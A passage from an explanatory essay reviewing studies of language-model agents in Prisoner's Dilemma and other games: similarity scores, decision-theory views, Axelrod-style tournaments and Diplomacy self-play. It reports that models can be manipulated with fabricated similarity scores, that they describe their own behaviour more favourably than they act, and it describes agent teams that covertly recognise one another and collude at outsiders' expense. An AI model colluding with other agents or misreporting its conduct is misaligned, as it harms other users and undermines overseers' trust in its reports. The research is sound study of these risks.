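Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning each model wrote before choosing for 17 kinds of justification. Throughout, the models treated their own payoff as an important consideration and rarely appealed to the players' total payoff. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and at its peak appeared in 96% of one model's answers. So these models seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more, which is the reason Hofstadter gave. But the prompt had told them to pursue their own points, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would care about a partner without that instruction.

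GPT-5.4 mini also accepted that the other agent would reason as it did. At a score of 100%, it argued that defection is dominant and that both agents would see this and therefore defect. Defenders of dominance point to this gap in Hofstadter's argument. Claude Haiku wrote much the same at 100%, which may explain why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores. At 80%, some of its answers made this argument and others made the calculation that favoured cooperating.

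At the threshold score of 50%, cooperating and defecting had equal expected payoffs, and Kimi's choice varied. It cooperated in one answer because that made mutual cooperation possible, and defected in another because defection has the better worst case and is robust to a small error in the score.

### Changing the payoffs, the wording and the game

If the models were calculating, their choices should change when a change in payoffs moves the threshold for cooperating, and not otherwise. Several models followed this pattern. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues also raised the value of a partner's cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% in one version of the game and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once scores reached somewhere between 10%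 and 30%, while GPT-5.4 mini still defected.

Some models responded differently when the prompt stated how different the other agent was instead of how similar, even though "30% different" means the same as "70% similar". With the "different" wording, Gemini behaved much the same and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only when told that the other agent was 0% different, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. A designer who relied on similarity scores would have to choose one phrasing and test each model with it.

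Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In the three-player public goods game, the theoretical threshold is again 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates, starting at a score of 60%. DeepSeek's and Gemma's rates never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku contributed nothing. One difficulty is that if each partner has a 50% chance of following, both follow only a quarter of the time.

Gemma and Gemini misread the similarity score in a different way in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but both lose 10 points if they crash. With a score of 0%, Gemma always drove straight on, and Gemini swerved less often than it did without a score. Their reasoning was that a completely different agent would do the opposite, so there could be no crash. In the theory, a similarity of zero means only that the other agent's choice is independent,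 so a crash is still possible.

### Scores built from coin tosses

A score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the partner will play. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, so merely mentioning a comparison had some effect on them.

Kundu and colleagues then described the score's supposed source to five models and told them to think hard about how important that source was. They used seven published tests, with questions ranging from expert mathematics and moral dilemmas to whether the respondent would like to drive a bus. They also added three sources of their own: behaviour in the same game, a sequence of coin tosses and a sequence of die rolls. An outside process generated both sequences and assigned them to each agent, regardless of what the agent said.

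The source of the similarity score made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting. Of the four models that responded to similarity, Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated about as readily based on matching coin tosses as on a meaningful score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the coins and dice as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

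This reasoning error is also a security problem, because whoever controls the score can persuade such an agent to cooperate and then defect against it. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

### Measured similarity and what it earned

The experiments so far used invented similarity scores. To measure the five models' actual similarity, Kundu and colleagues gave them four of the tests, using 150 questions from each, and recorded how often their answers agreed. Each model also rated another model's answers and reasoning for similarity to its own, without being shown its own answers. Nearly all the agreement rates and similarity ratings fell between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models'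 answers differed widely. The models still rated one another as highly similar on that exam, and these ratings depended more on the model giving the rating than on the model being rated.

The researchers then gave the players these scores and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows average payoffs, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated.

| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Models' own ratings |
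|---|---|---|
| Decision theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The same five models therefore either almost always defected or mostly cooperated, depending on how their similarity was measured. Showing the judging models less information changed the results again. With personality questions, the average was 1.40 when they saw only the answers and 1.80 when they saw only the explanations.

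If GPT-5.4 mini always defects, this group can average at most 1.80, even if the other four always cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini would then average 2.6, counting a game against its own copy, and the others would average 1.6 each. High test scores did not reveal that GPT-5.4 mini never cooperates, which was the one difference that mattered.

Agreement between answers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two models that answered the moral questions at random would agree about 49% of the time. Some of the questions, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake, are so easy that any two competent models will agree on them, whatever they do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

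Kundu and colleagues say their best results match those of contracts, the most effective mechanism in *CoopEval*. But they seem to be comparing payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one of the twelve measures based on the models' own ratings beat the payoff of 1.77 that *CoopEval* reported for repetition, and none of the four based on agreement between answers did.

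### Copies and correlated strangers

A model might cooperate with its copy out of something like loyalty, rather than because it expects the copy to make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* separated these explanations by varying who the partner was and whether the partner's choice would match the model's. When the choices would match, the seven frontier models tested cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

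Superrationality predicts this pattern, and a shared brand name matters less than the idea's supporters or critics might expect, because a model can cooperate just as much with an unrelated agent whose choices are correlated with its own. But the prompts told the models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, so they did not have to judge that themselves. The coin-toss results suggest that some would judge it badly.

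The seven models also differed greatly. Instructing them to be rational made some more cooperative and others less, and they varied in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner in repeated games. Two developers using different models could therefore give their agents the same instruction and get opposite defaults.

### Playing against one's own model

In practice, an agent is more likely to learn which model its partner runs than to receive a percentage. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. The players could not communicate, each game lasted one round, and each model had to maximise its own reward. They ran about 53,000 games and rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

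They scored each result from −1, the worst joint outcome, to 1, the best. A score of 0 meant the players did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the cap game, where that equilibrium is mutual defection, the score would be the average rate of cooperation.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and a game where the players want to match but prefer different options. The other eleven models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models in this group did not consistently score higher.

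It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation came from knowing that the partner was a copy, because Sinishaw and colleagues do not report how the same models played against an unidentified partner, and some older models, such as GPT-4o, cooperate fairly often with anyone. The Gemini and GPT results suggest more strongly that this knowledge mattered, because recent models from both families defected in Kundu and colleagues' game when the prompt did not mention similarity.

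Several small models did badly when the players had to choose different actions. Three Gemma models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies tended to pick the same action. As in the problem of the two jobs described earlier, copies with nothing to tell them apart can do no better than toss separate coins, which would score about 0 here. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so it probably used some asymmetry in the prompt, such as whether it was Player 1 or Player 2.

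Playing in teams was harder still. Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three agents each, leaving out Gemini and GPT because of the cost. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, while most of the others scored below 0 in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every game. The main exception was a game that rewarded both teams only if a target number of agents in each team took a given action. An agent in a team has to predict how several others will divide themselves among the options, which is a much larger problem than matching one copy. Whether frontier models would also fail remains untested.

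### Similarity inside the network

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured similarity from models' internal activity rather than from prompts or test answers. They fed the same texts to 23 models with public weights, recorded the activity each text produced, and compared the patterns for all 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity ranged from 0.11, for two Gemma models of different sizes, to 0.92, for Phi-4 with itself, so models from the same family were not always similar.

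The pairs then played four games that reward some form of cooperation. The closest to a Prisoner's Dilemma was a five-round public goods game. Each player started with $100 and chose how much to put in a pot, which grew by 30% and was then split equally. Each dollar contributed therefore returned 65 cents to each player, so the contributor lost 35 cents and the partner gained 65.

| Game | Estimated gain as similarity rises from 0 to 1 |
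|---|---|
| Guessing a partner's word from a one-word hint | 88% |
| Public goods | 35% |
| Dividing a dollar, with nothing for either player if the claims exceed it | 30% |
| Guessing two thirds of the average number | 4.5% |

These figures use similarity measured on general text. Measuring it on other texts gave smaller but still significant effects in most of the games. The link remained when Potter and colleagues controlled for differences in ability, and when they controlled for model size, shared family and exact identity. In the public goods and dollar games, it also remained after they controlled for how far apart the two players' choices were.

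This is evidence that similar models cooperate better, but not that they reason superrationally. The researchers measured similarity separately from the games, and the design didn't require models to know how similar their partners were. Players also saw each other's choices and reasoning after each round of the repeated games, so they could adapt to each other. Cooperation was most strongly linked to similarity in the networks' early layers. Potter and colleagues take this to mean that the pairs shared a basic understanding of words, which would help in a guessing game whether or not either player was tempted to defect.

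Similarity also had a drawback. When pairs brainstormed and then wrote stories, haiku and other short texts, the more similar pairs produced work that was less varied and about equal in quality. A company that used one model for all its agents to make them cooperate might get fewer ideas from them.

### What models say about decision theory

Another way to find out whether models are superrational is to ask them the standard question, Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. CDT recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in the closed one. EDT and FDT recommend taking only the closed box, or "one-boxing", much as they recommend cooperating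 with a copy.

DTBench, a test created by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains 537 questions about situations of this kind. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of them have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory implies. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 ask what the model itself would recommend, and the answers show how strongly it favours EDT.

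More capable models tend to lean further in this direction. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check of seven models in early 2026, cites a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues that found this trend both in models that are better at decision theory and in models that are more capable in general. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes the tests it ran on them, now has a section on the subject.

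Nobody has established why the link exists. All seven models in the informal check were one-boxers. The explanations proposed there include that people who write about decision theory online may favour one-boxing, or that human raters may reward answers that sound cooperative. If either is right, a model could give the evidential answer without using evidential reasoning when it acts.

EDT may also be the wrong label, since FDT gives the same answer on most of these problems. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 answers when asked which theory is correct. The smoking case described earlier is one of the few where the two theories differ, because an agent should abstain under simple EDT and smoke under FDT. All six models that answered it in the informal check chose to smoke, although Kimi had little confidence in its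 answer.

Changing the stakes suggests that some of these views are shallow. A follow-up question in the informal check reduced the $1 million to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is now worth about $991 on average and taking both boxes about $1,010, so EDT and FDT both recommend taking both. DeepSeek and Grok each did this calculation, but only DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes. The post treats Grok's answer as the more principled, but DeepSeek's is the one that EDT and FDT recommend.

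### Do stated views predict play?

An FDT agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.6 Sol endorses FDT every time, but GPT-5.6 Luna achieved only about half of the possible gain against its own copy, and GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. The comparison is only suggestive because these are different models, but it gives no reason to assume that a developer's models act on the theory that one of them endorses.

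Kimi K2.6 offers some evidence that a model's stated views are connected to how it plays. Before any extra training, none of its 20 answers called cooperating with a twin irrational, and it cooperated at high similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. When researchers trained it in games that rewarded defecting against copies, it also became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct theory. Its views and play changed together, but the training acted on both, and this does not show that asking an untrained model would reveal how it plays.

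Kimi's written reasoning also shows how little may separate cooperation from defection, which a short answer about the correct theory would not reveal. In a sample from the start of training, Kimi faced a copy of itself in a game with the cap game's payoffs, each reduced by 1. It first concluded that defection was dominant and that both copies would see this. It then recalled Hofstadter, decided that it was in effect choosing for both of them, wavered several more times and cooperated.

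Models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly in other areas. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, misusing a tool or lying, then compared the answers with what they did. There was almost no correlation (0.04). Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it to predict the behaviour of capable AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant, and describing it too favourably. The study did not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a model's account of how it would treat its copy could easily have the same weakness. According to Anthropic's summary of its tests, Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

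Observing a few decisions works better. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* introduces a method that uses only 5 to 10 trial scenarios per model to explain about half of the variation in that model's behaviour in new scenarios, and 70% in the best-predicted case. A designer who wants to know an agent's default should therefore observe its decisions in trial scenarios, but should still expect to be wrong fairly often.

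### Why some studies find defection and others cooperation

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which seems to contradict the near-total defection that Kundu and colleagues found. In one experiment it describes, three models played against opponents that defected at different rates, and all three cooperated at least as much as a typical person.

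The age of the models explains part of the difference. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, while every newer model almost always defected. Much of the early research used models from GPT-4o's generation or older. Newer models also differ from one another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different developers and generations have become alike in competitive games but still differ in how much they cooperate.

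The number of rounds also matters. The models in that study knew they were playing ten rounds with the same partner, whereas Kundu and colleagues' models played once. Even a player that knows which round is last has a reason to cooperate early on if it expects its partner to return cooperation for a while. We therefore can't infer whether a model is superrational from its cooperation over ten rounds or from its defection in a single round with a stranger.

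Studies also give the models different goals. Most of the one-shot experiments here told models to maximise their own points. In the hidden-effort games described earlier, models went from almost never cooperating to almost always cooperating when they were told to maximise the group's total instead. The story around the game can matter too. The survey cites 2023 work by Lorè and Heydari that distinguished a model's grasp of a game's structure from its response to context, such as whether the game is about diplomatic relations or a casual friend.

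Studies disagree even on whether the size of the payoffs affects cooperation. Kundu and colleagues found that multiplying all payoffs by 10 changed almost nothing, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that both payoff scale and prompt language affect cooperation. A cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs in English may not hold for the same model with other payoffs or in other languages.

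## Which default earns more under competition?

Users tend to keep agents that earn them more, and developers tend to copy agents that sell. If this process removes cooperators, a developer who builds one only postpones mutual defection. Whether cooperators survive depends partly on what counts as success. It could mean outscoring the current partner, earning a high total across all partners, or raising the combined payoff of everyone in the game. A default can rank first on one of these measures and last on another.

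### How well cooperators must recognise one another

Suppose agents meet at random and play the cap game once. A share *p* of them cooperate with any partner they judge to be another cooperator, and the rest always defect. A cooperator recognises another cooperator with probability *t* and mistakes a defector for one with probability *f*.

In the cap game, an agent gets 1 point under mutual defection. From that baseline, it loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 2 if its partner does. Two cooperators therefore average 1 + *t* each when they meet, and a cooperator that meets a defector averages 1 − *f*. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *p*, so its overall average is *p*(1 + *t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), or 1 + *pt* − (1 − *p*)*f*. A defector gains 2 whenever it meets a cooperator that misjudges it, so it averages 1 + 2*pf*.

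Cooperators earn more if *pt* − (1 − *p*)*f* > 2*pf*, which simplifies to *t*/*f* > (1 + *p*)/*p*. When they make up 10% of the population, they must be more than 11 times as likely to accept another cooperator as to accept a defector. The threshold falls to 3 times when they make up half the population, and it never drops below 2 times.

| Average payoffs (cooperators, defectors) | 10% cooperators | 50% cooperators |
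|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone (*t* = 1, *f* = 1) | 0.20, 1.20 | 1.00, 2.00 |
| Often fooled (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.5) | 0.64, 1.10 | 1.20, 1.50 |
| Rarely fooled (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 1.00, 1.02 | 1.40, 1.10 |
| Never fooled (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0) | 1.09, 1.00 | 1.45, 1.00 |

Agents that cooperate with everyone have a ratio of 1, so they earn less than the defectors around them at any share, and the gap is always exactly 1. The same is true of a prosocial agent with λ above 1, unless something keeps selfish agents away from it. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so its *f* is zero and it earns more than defectors at any share.

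A superrational agent could fall in any of the last three rows, depending on how well it judges similarity. The models that accepted matching coin tosses as evidence in Kundu and colleagues' experiment would be easy to fool. Even agents that are rarely fooled do slightly worse than defectors when they make up 10% of the population, but they do better at 12.5%. Whether the same default dies out or takes over can therefore depend on how common it already is.

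The rows rank differently by group welfare, measured as the population's average payoff. With equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, agents that cooperate with everyone raise the average from 1 to 1.5. Agents that are rarely fooled raise it only to 1.25, because they refuse to cooperate with most defectors. Selection then reverses the order, since the unconditional cooperators disappear and the average returns to 1, while the agents that are rarely fooled take over and raise it to 1.9.

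Random pairing is the hardest case for cooperators. Suppose agents that cooperate with everyone meet other cooperators with probability *a*, and defectors meet cooperators with probability *b*. Cooperators then earn more than defectors when *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half, the same threshold as for similarity between two agents. A platform that mostly matched agents from the same provider could produce such a gap without its agents having to recognise one another.

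### What repeated play adds

In a one-shot game, an agent has to judge its partner from outside evidence, such as its code or a similarity score, but in a repeated game it can watch what the partner does. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates with another tit for tat every time and with a constant defector once, so *t* is 1 and *f* is 1/10. By the formula above, it earns more than constant defectors once it makes up more than a ninth of the population. With 100 rounds, that threshold falls to just over 1%.

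The table shows the results when tit for tat, a constant cooperator and a constant defector each play ten rounds of the cap game against one another and against copies of themselves.

| Points earned | Against constant cooperator | Against tit for tat | Against constant defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cooperator | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Tit for tat | 20 | 20 | 9 | 49 |
| Constant defector | 30 | 12 | 10 | 52 |

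The constant defector never scores less than its opponent, and here it also has the highest total, but only because the constant cooperator is playing. Without that player, tit for tat has 29 points and the defector 22. Under replicator dynamics with equal starting shares, defectors grow from a third of the population to about 41% while there are still many cooperators to exploit. They then die out, leaving about 92% tit for tat and 8% constant cooperators.

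### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod found the same pattern in much larger contests, which Hofstadter described in May 1983. In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. Fourteen people entered, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Anatol Rapoport submitted the shortest entry, tit for tat, and it won.

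Axelrod sent a full analysis of the first round to everyone who wanted to enter a second. Many of the 62 new entries were designed to exploit forgiving opponents, but tit for tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the original code for all 63 programs (the 62 entries plus a random one) running again so that researchers can repeat the contest.

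Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than its partner has. It won on total points because so many partners ended up cooperating with it. A program called Joss played like tit for tat but lost points by answering 10% of its partner's cooperative moves with a surprise defection. Against tit for tat, the first surprise defection set off a long run of alternating retaliation, and a second locked both programs into mutual defection for the rest of the match.

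Axelrod simulated selection by running the second tournament repeatedly, giving each program a share of the next population in proportion to its score. One program in the top fifteen, Harrington, defected before its opponent did. It grew for about 200 generations, until the weaker programs it exploited became scarce. By the thousandth generation it was extinct, and tit for tat was in the lead and growing faster than any other program.

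These results favour reciprocity, which a patient self-interested agent can also practise, and they do not apply to one-shot games. They also depend on which strategies enter, and, as Hofstadter stressed, no strategy is best against every field of opponents. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second.

### A team that recognised its own members

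In 2004 researchers reran the contest for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book and let people enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton won with programs that identified one another by a prearranged sequence of opening moves. Some of these programs were leaders and the rest were ordinary members. When an ordinary member identified a leader, it kept cooperating while the leader defected and collected 5 points a round. Ordinary members defected against outsiders, which held down rivals' scores.

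Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Southampton submitted 112 of the 223 entries in the league played under standard rules and took the top three places. Its best program scored 117,057, about 16% more than the best independent entry, grim trigger. But according to a news report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004), many of the team's other programs finished at the bottom. The strategy suited a developer who needed one winner, but a user given one of the helper programs would have done very badly.

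The helpers can do well too when moves sometimes go wrong. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007), Rogers, Dash and colleagues, who built the winning team, ran experiments with one leader, four helpers and eighteen independent programs. Noise switched one move in ten from cooperation to defection or the reverse. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the helpers 2.29 and the best independent program 2.22. Accidental defections kept setting off retaliation among the independent programs, whereas team members that had recognised each other ignored such defections.

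Recognition raised the team's payoff at the other players' expense and lowered the welfare of the whole group. The eighteen outsiders averaged 2.20 points a round without the team and 2.04 with it, and the average for all 23 players was 2.11. When Rogers and colleagues let high scorers multiply over successive tournaments, selection still favored the team, and one of its five programs took over the population 94% of the time.

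The password's length determined the team's *t* and *f*. A longer password made mistakes rarer but used up more rounds. Rogers and colleagues used error-correcting codes from communications engineering to get more accuracy from each move. To guard against impostors, they gave leaders and ordinary members different passwords, and an ordinary member that recognised another checked that its partner kept cooperating.

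Colluding teams may be hard for outsiders to detect. Slany and Kienreich, who had entered such teams themselves, examined a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant. Two low-scoring programs seemed to give in to the winner after a particular run of moves. They also gave in for a while to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which contained no password. It had apparently triggered them by accident through an ordinary attempt to repair cooperation. Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

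The Southampton programs were not superrational, because their designers had agreed on the signal beforehand and the helpers gave up points that a superrational agent would have kept. But a provider whose agents favour one another would gain more as its market share grew, just as such a team gains from adding helpers. Slany and Kienreich estimate that 100 extra helpers would have raised the leader of one of their own teams from about 96,000 points to 196,000.

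### Language models under selection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, applied Axelrod's method to language models. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. They all played one another with Axelrod's payoffs. Those that earned more per move than average then gained copies at the expense of the rest, and this process ran for five phases. The prompts told the models to maximise their total score and gave the probability that the match would end after each round.

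| Chance that a round is the last | Cooperation rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation rate, GPT-4o mini | Final copies of Gemini and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 and 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 and 0 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, as in the cap game, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. In the last row, that chance is one quarter. Gemini switched to defection there, as a self-interested agent should, while GPT-4o mini never defected first and had died out by the third phase. Besides Gemini, the only survivor was a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

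Over the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.171. The averages are close partly because Gemini's includes the later phases, when there was nobody left to exploit. Gemini won under selection, but it left nearly every player, itself included, defecting in nearly every round and earning about 1 point per move, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

In longer matches, being cooperative did not put a model at a disadvantage. When each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, GPT-4o mini gained a copy and Gemini did not. A program that estimated which of four simple strategies it was probably facing, and played the best reply, gained the most. In a final tournament with the same 10% chance, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini and GPT-4o mini started with four copies each, alongside that program and a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their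 moves. Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini, but it finished with five copies, while Gemini finished with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that are now old. Their rounding rule also hides small differences, because a strategy with two copies must earn about 12% more than average to gain a third copy. That helps explain why no population changed in the 25% tournament shown here. The collapse at 75% is far too large to be a rounding effect, and it fits what Tewolde and colleagues found when they applied selection to models in one-shot games without any rules.

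Language models did not acquire their habits through this kind of selection, so their behaviour can differ from what it would favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* had models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and calculated which of four standard strategies would prevail in an evolving population. The evolutionary model predicted that defection would take over as the stakes rose, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated more, and Mistral Large hardly changed. The paper attributes this to alignment training and to human patterns of reasoning in the training data. If so, competition could later undo the models' cooperation at high stakes.

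### Partners and rivals

Most tournaments record only what happened between particular opponents. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) worked out each model's whole strategy so they could calculate how it would do against any opponent. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The prompt used neutral labels and explained that the final reward was the total number of points, but set no other goal.

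Two classes of strategy, rivals and partners, correspond to two of the measures of success. A rival never earns less than any opponent it plays. The simplest rival always defects. A partner cooperates fully with its own copy, and no opponent can earn more against it than it earns with that copy. A partner may score lower than its opponent in some matches, but the opponent can't earn more by exploiting it than by cooperating.

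In an endless game, all five models were partners. When each round had a 1% chance of being the last, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still were. Claude Sonnet 4 no longer was because it played Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Against a constant defector in the cap game, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. That averages 2, the same as it would earn by cooperating. But if the game may end after any round, defecting earns more on average, because the 3 comes before the 1. Claude played Forgiver even when the chance of ending was one half.

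Yet Forgiver was the most successful strategy when Pal and colleagues calculated tournaments among the five models. Across fifteen versions of the experiment, Claude won twelve tournaments when strategies also played their own copies and eleven when they did not. The other models were mostly cooperative as well, so Claude's forgiveness rarely lowered its payoff much, but a few constant defectors could have changed the ranking.

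Adding a single sentence to the instructions could turn cooperation into defection. When told to try to get more points than the other agent, four of the five models always defected. That instruction makes the game zero-sum, so defection is the right response. But Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also defected almost always when told to maximise their own points. In a long game this is a mistake, because a constant defector soon earns only 1 point a round from any partner that retaliates, while a cooperator can earn 3. These models seem to have treated maximising their own points as the same goal as beating the other agent. Many of the experiments described earlier used a similar instruction to maximise points, which may produce more defection in repeated games than self-interest justifies.

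The models made the opposite mistake when they knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. An opponent that defected in the last round would have beaten any of the other models. Pal and colleagues found no sign that any model reasoned backwards from the last round.

### Agents that learn whom to value

An agent that cares about others could avoid the fate of the unconditional cooperator if it learned whom to care about. The Bayesian Reciprocator, the evolving agent in Kleiman-Weiner et al., weights each partner's payoff by the probability it assigns to that partner having the same objective, then adds the result to its own payoff. In the cap game, it cooperates when that probability is above one half. It starts at exactly one half and updates after every action it sees. It also considers the reasons behind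 an action, so it does not count a refusal to help a known cheat as selfishness.

In the main simulations, these agents competed with selfish agents and with altruists who valued everyone equally. The costs and benefits differed in every game, so no agent could rely on a fixed rule such as tit for tat. Selfish agents did best when pairs played only one or two games together. From three games on, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. In matches of nine games, it remained the most common until about 30% of actions went wrong. The population's average payoff was high wherever the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type.

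It could also succeed when no two agents met twice, provided that enough of their games were public. It still worked when over 20% of actions went wrong, as long as everyone saw the same thing, but selfish agents won once observers misread 7.5% of what they saw. Misreadings led agents to form different opinions of the same player, and they didn't realise this because each assumed that the others had seen what it had.

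Kleiman-Weiner et al. also tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat, Forgiver, constant defectors and other fixed strategies. It was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were errors, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as much error. It treats one bad move as weak evidence, and it forgives more readily when it is already confident in a partner.

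This is the best evidence here that selection can favour agents that care about others. In the simulations, though, the selfish agents took the best immediate payoff and so revealed their selfishness within a few games. Kleiman-Weiner et al. argue that an agent cannot fake the signal without cooperating. But a patient agent could cooperate while the stakes were low and defect a single time when they were high. The fixed strategies in these simulations did not plan that far ahead.

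### Zero-sum training and Diplomacy

Selection also happens during training. Many game-playing systems learn by self-play, improving by playing copies of themselves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains why this suits two-player zero-sum games. Sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent, even though the program has trained only against copies of itself.

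Researchers tested the same approach in Diplomacy, a board game with mixed motives. Seven players compete for territory, and any two of them can gain by helping each other against the rest. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe the game as a mixture of teamwork and betrayal. They trained a network on more than 150,000 games between people, using the version without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added a search one step ahead, and their agent ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website.

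*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) then left out the human games and trained its agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, its results depended on the other players. One agent trained on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA among six agents trained on human data did no better than average. Each kind of agent had learned conventions that worked with others like it, so the majority had the advantage, as in the recognition model at the start of this section.

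DORA's trouble probably came from not sharing people's conventions for working together rather than from a lack of goodwill, since every player in Diplomacy is trying to win. Many such conventions are possible, and people use only a few. For example, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* notes that a self-play agent with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English. To address this, Diplodocus's developers kept self-play but held the agent close to the way people play. Diplodocus performed well with human players, and its developers tested two versions of it in a 200-game tournament that included experts.

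A superrational agent trained only with copies of itself could have the same problem. It would have learned to cooperate with partners that all shared its conventions, so its training score would not measure how well it would do as a minority among other developers' agents.

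## Which training and design choices favour each default?

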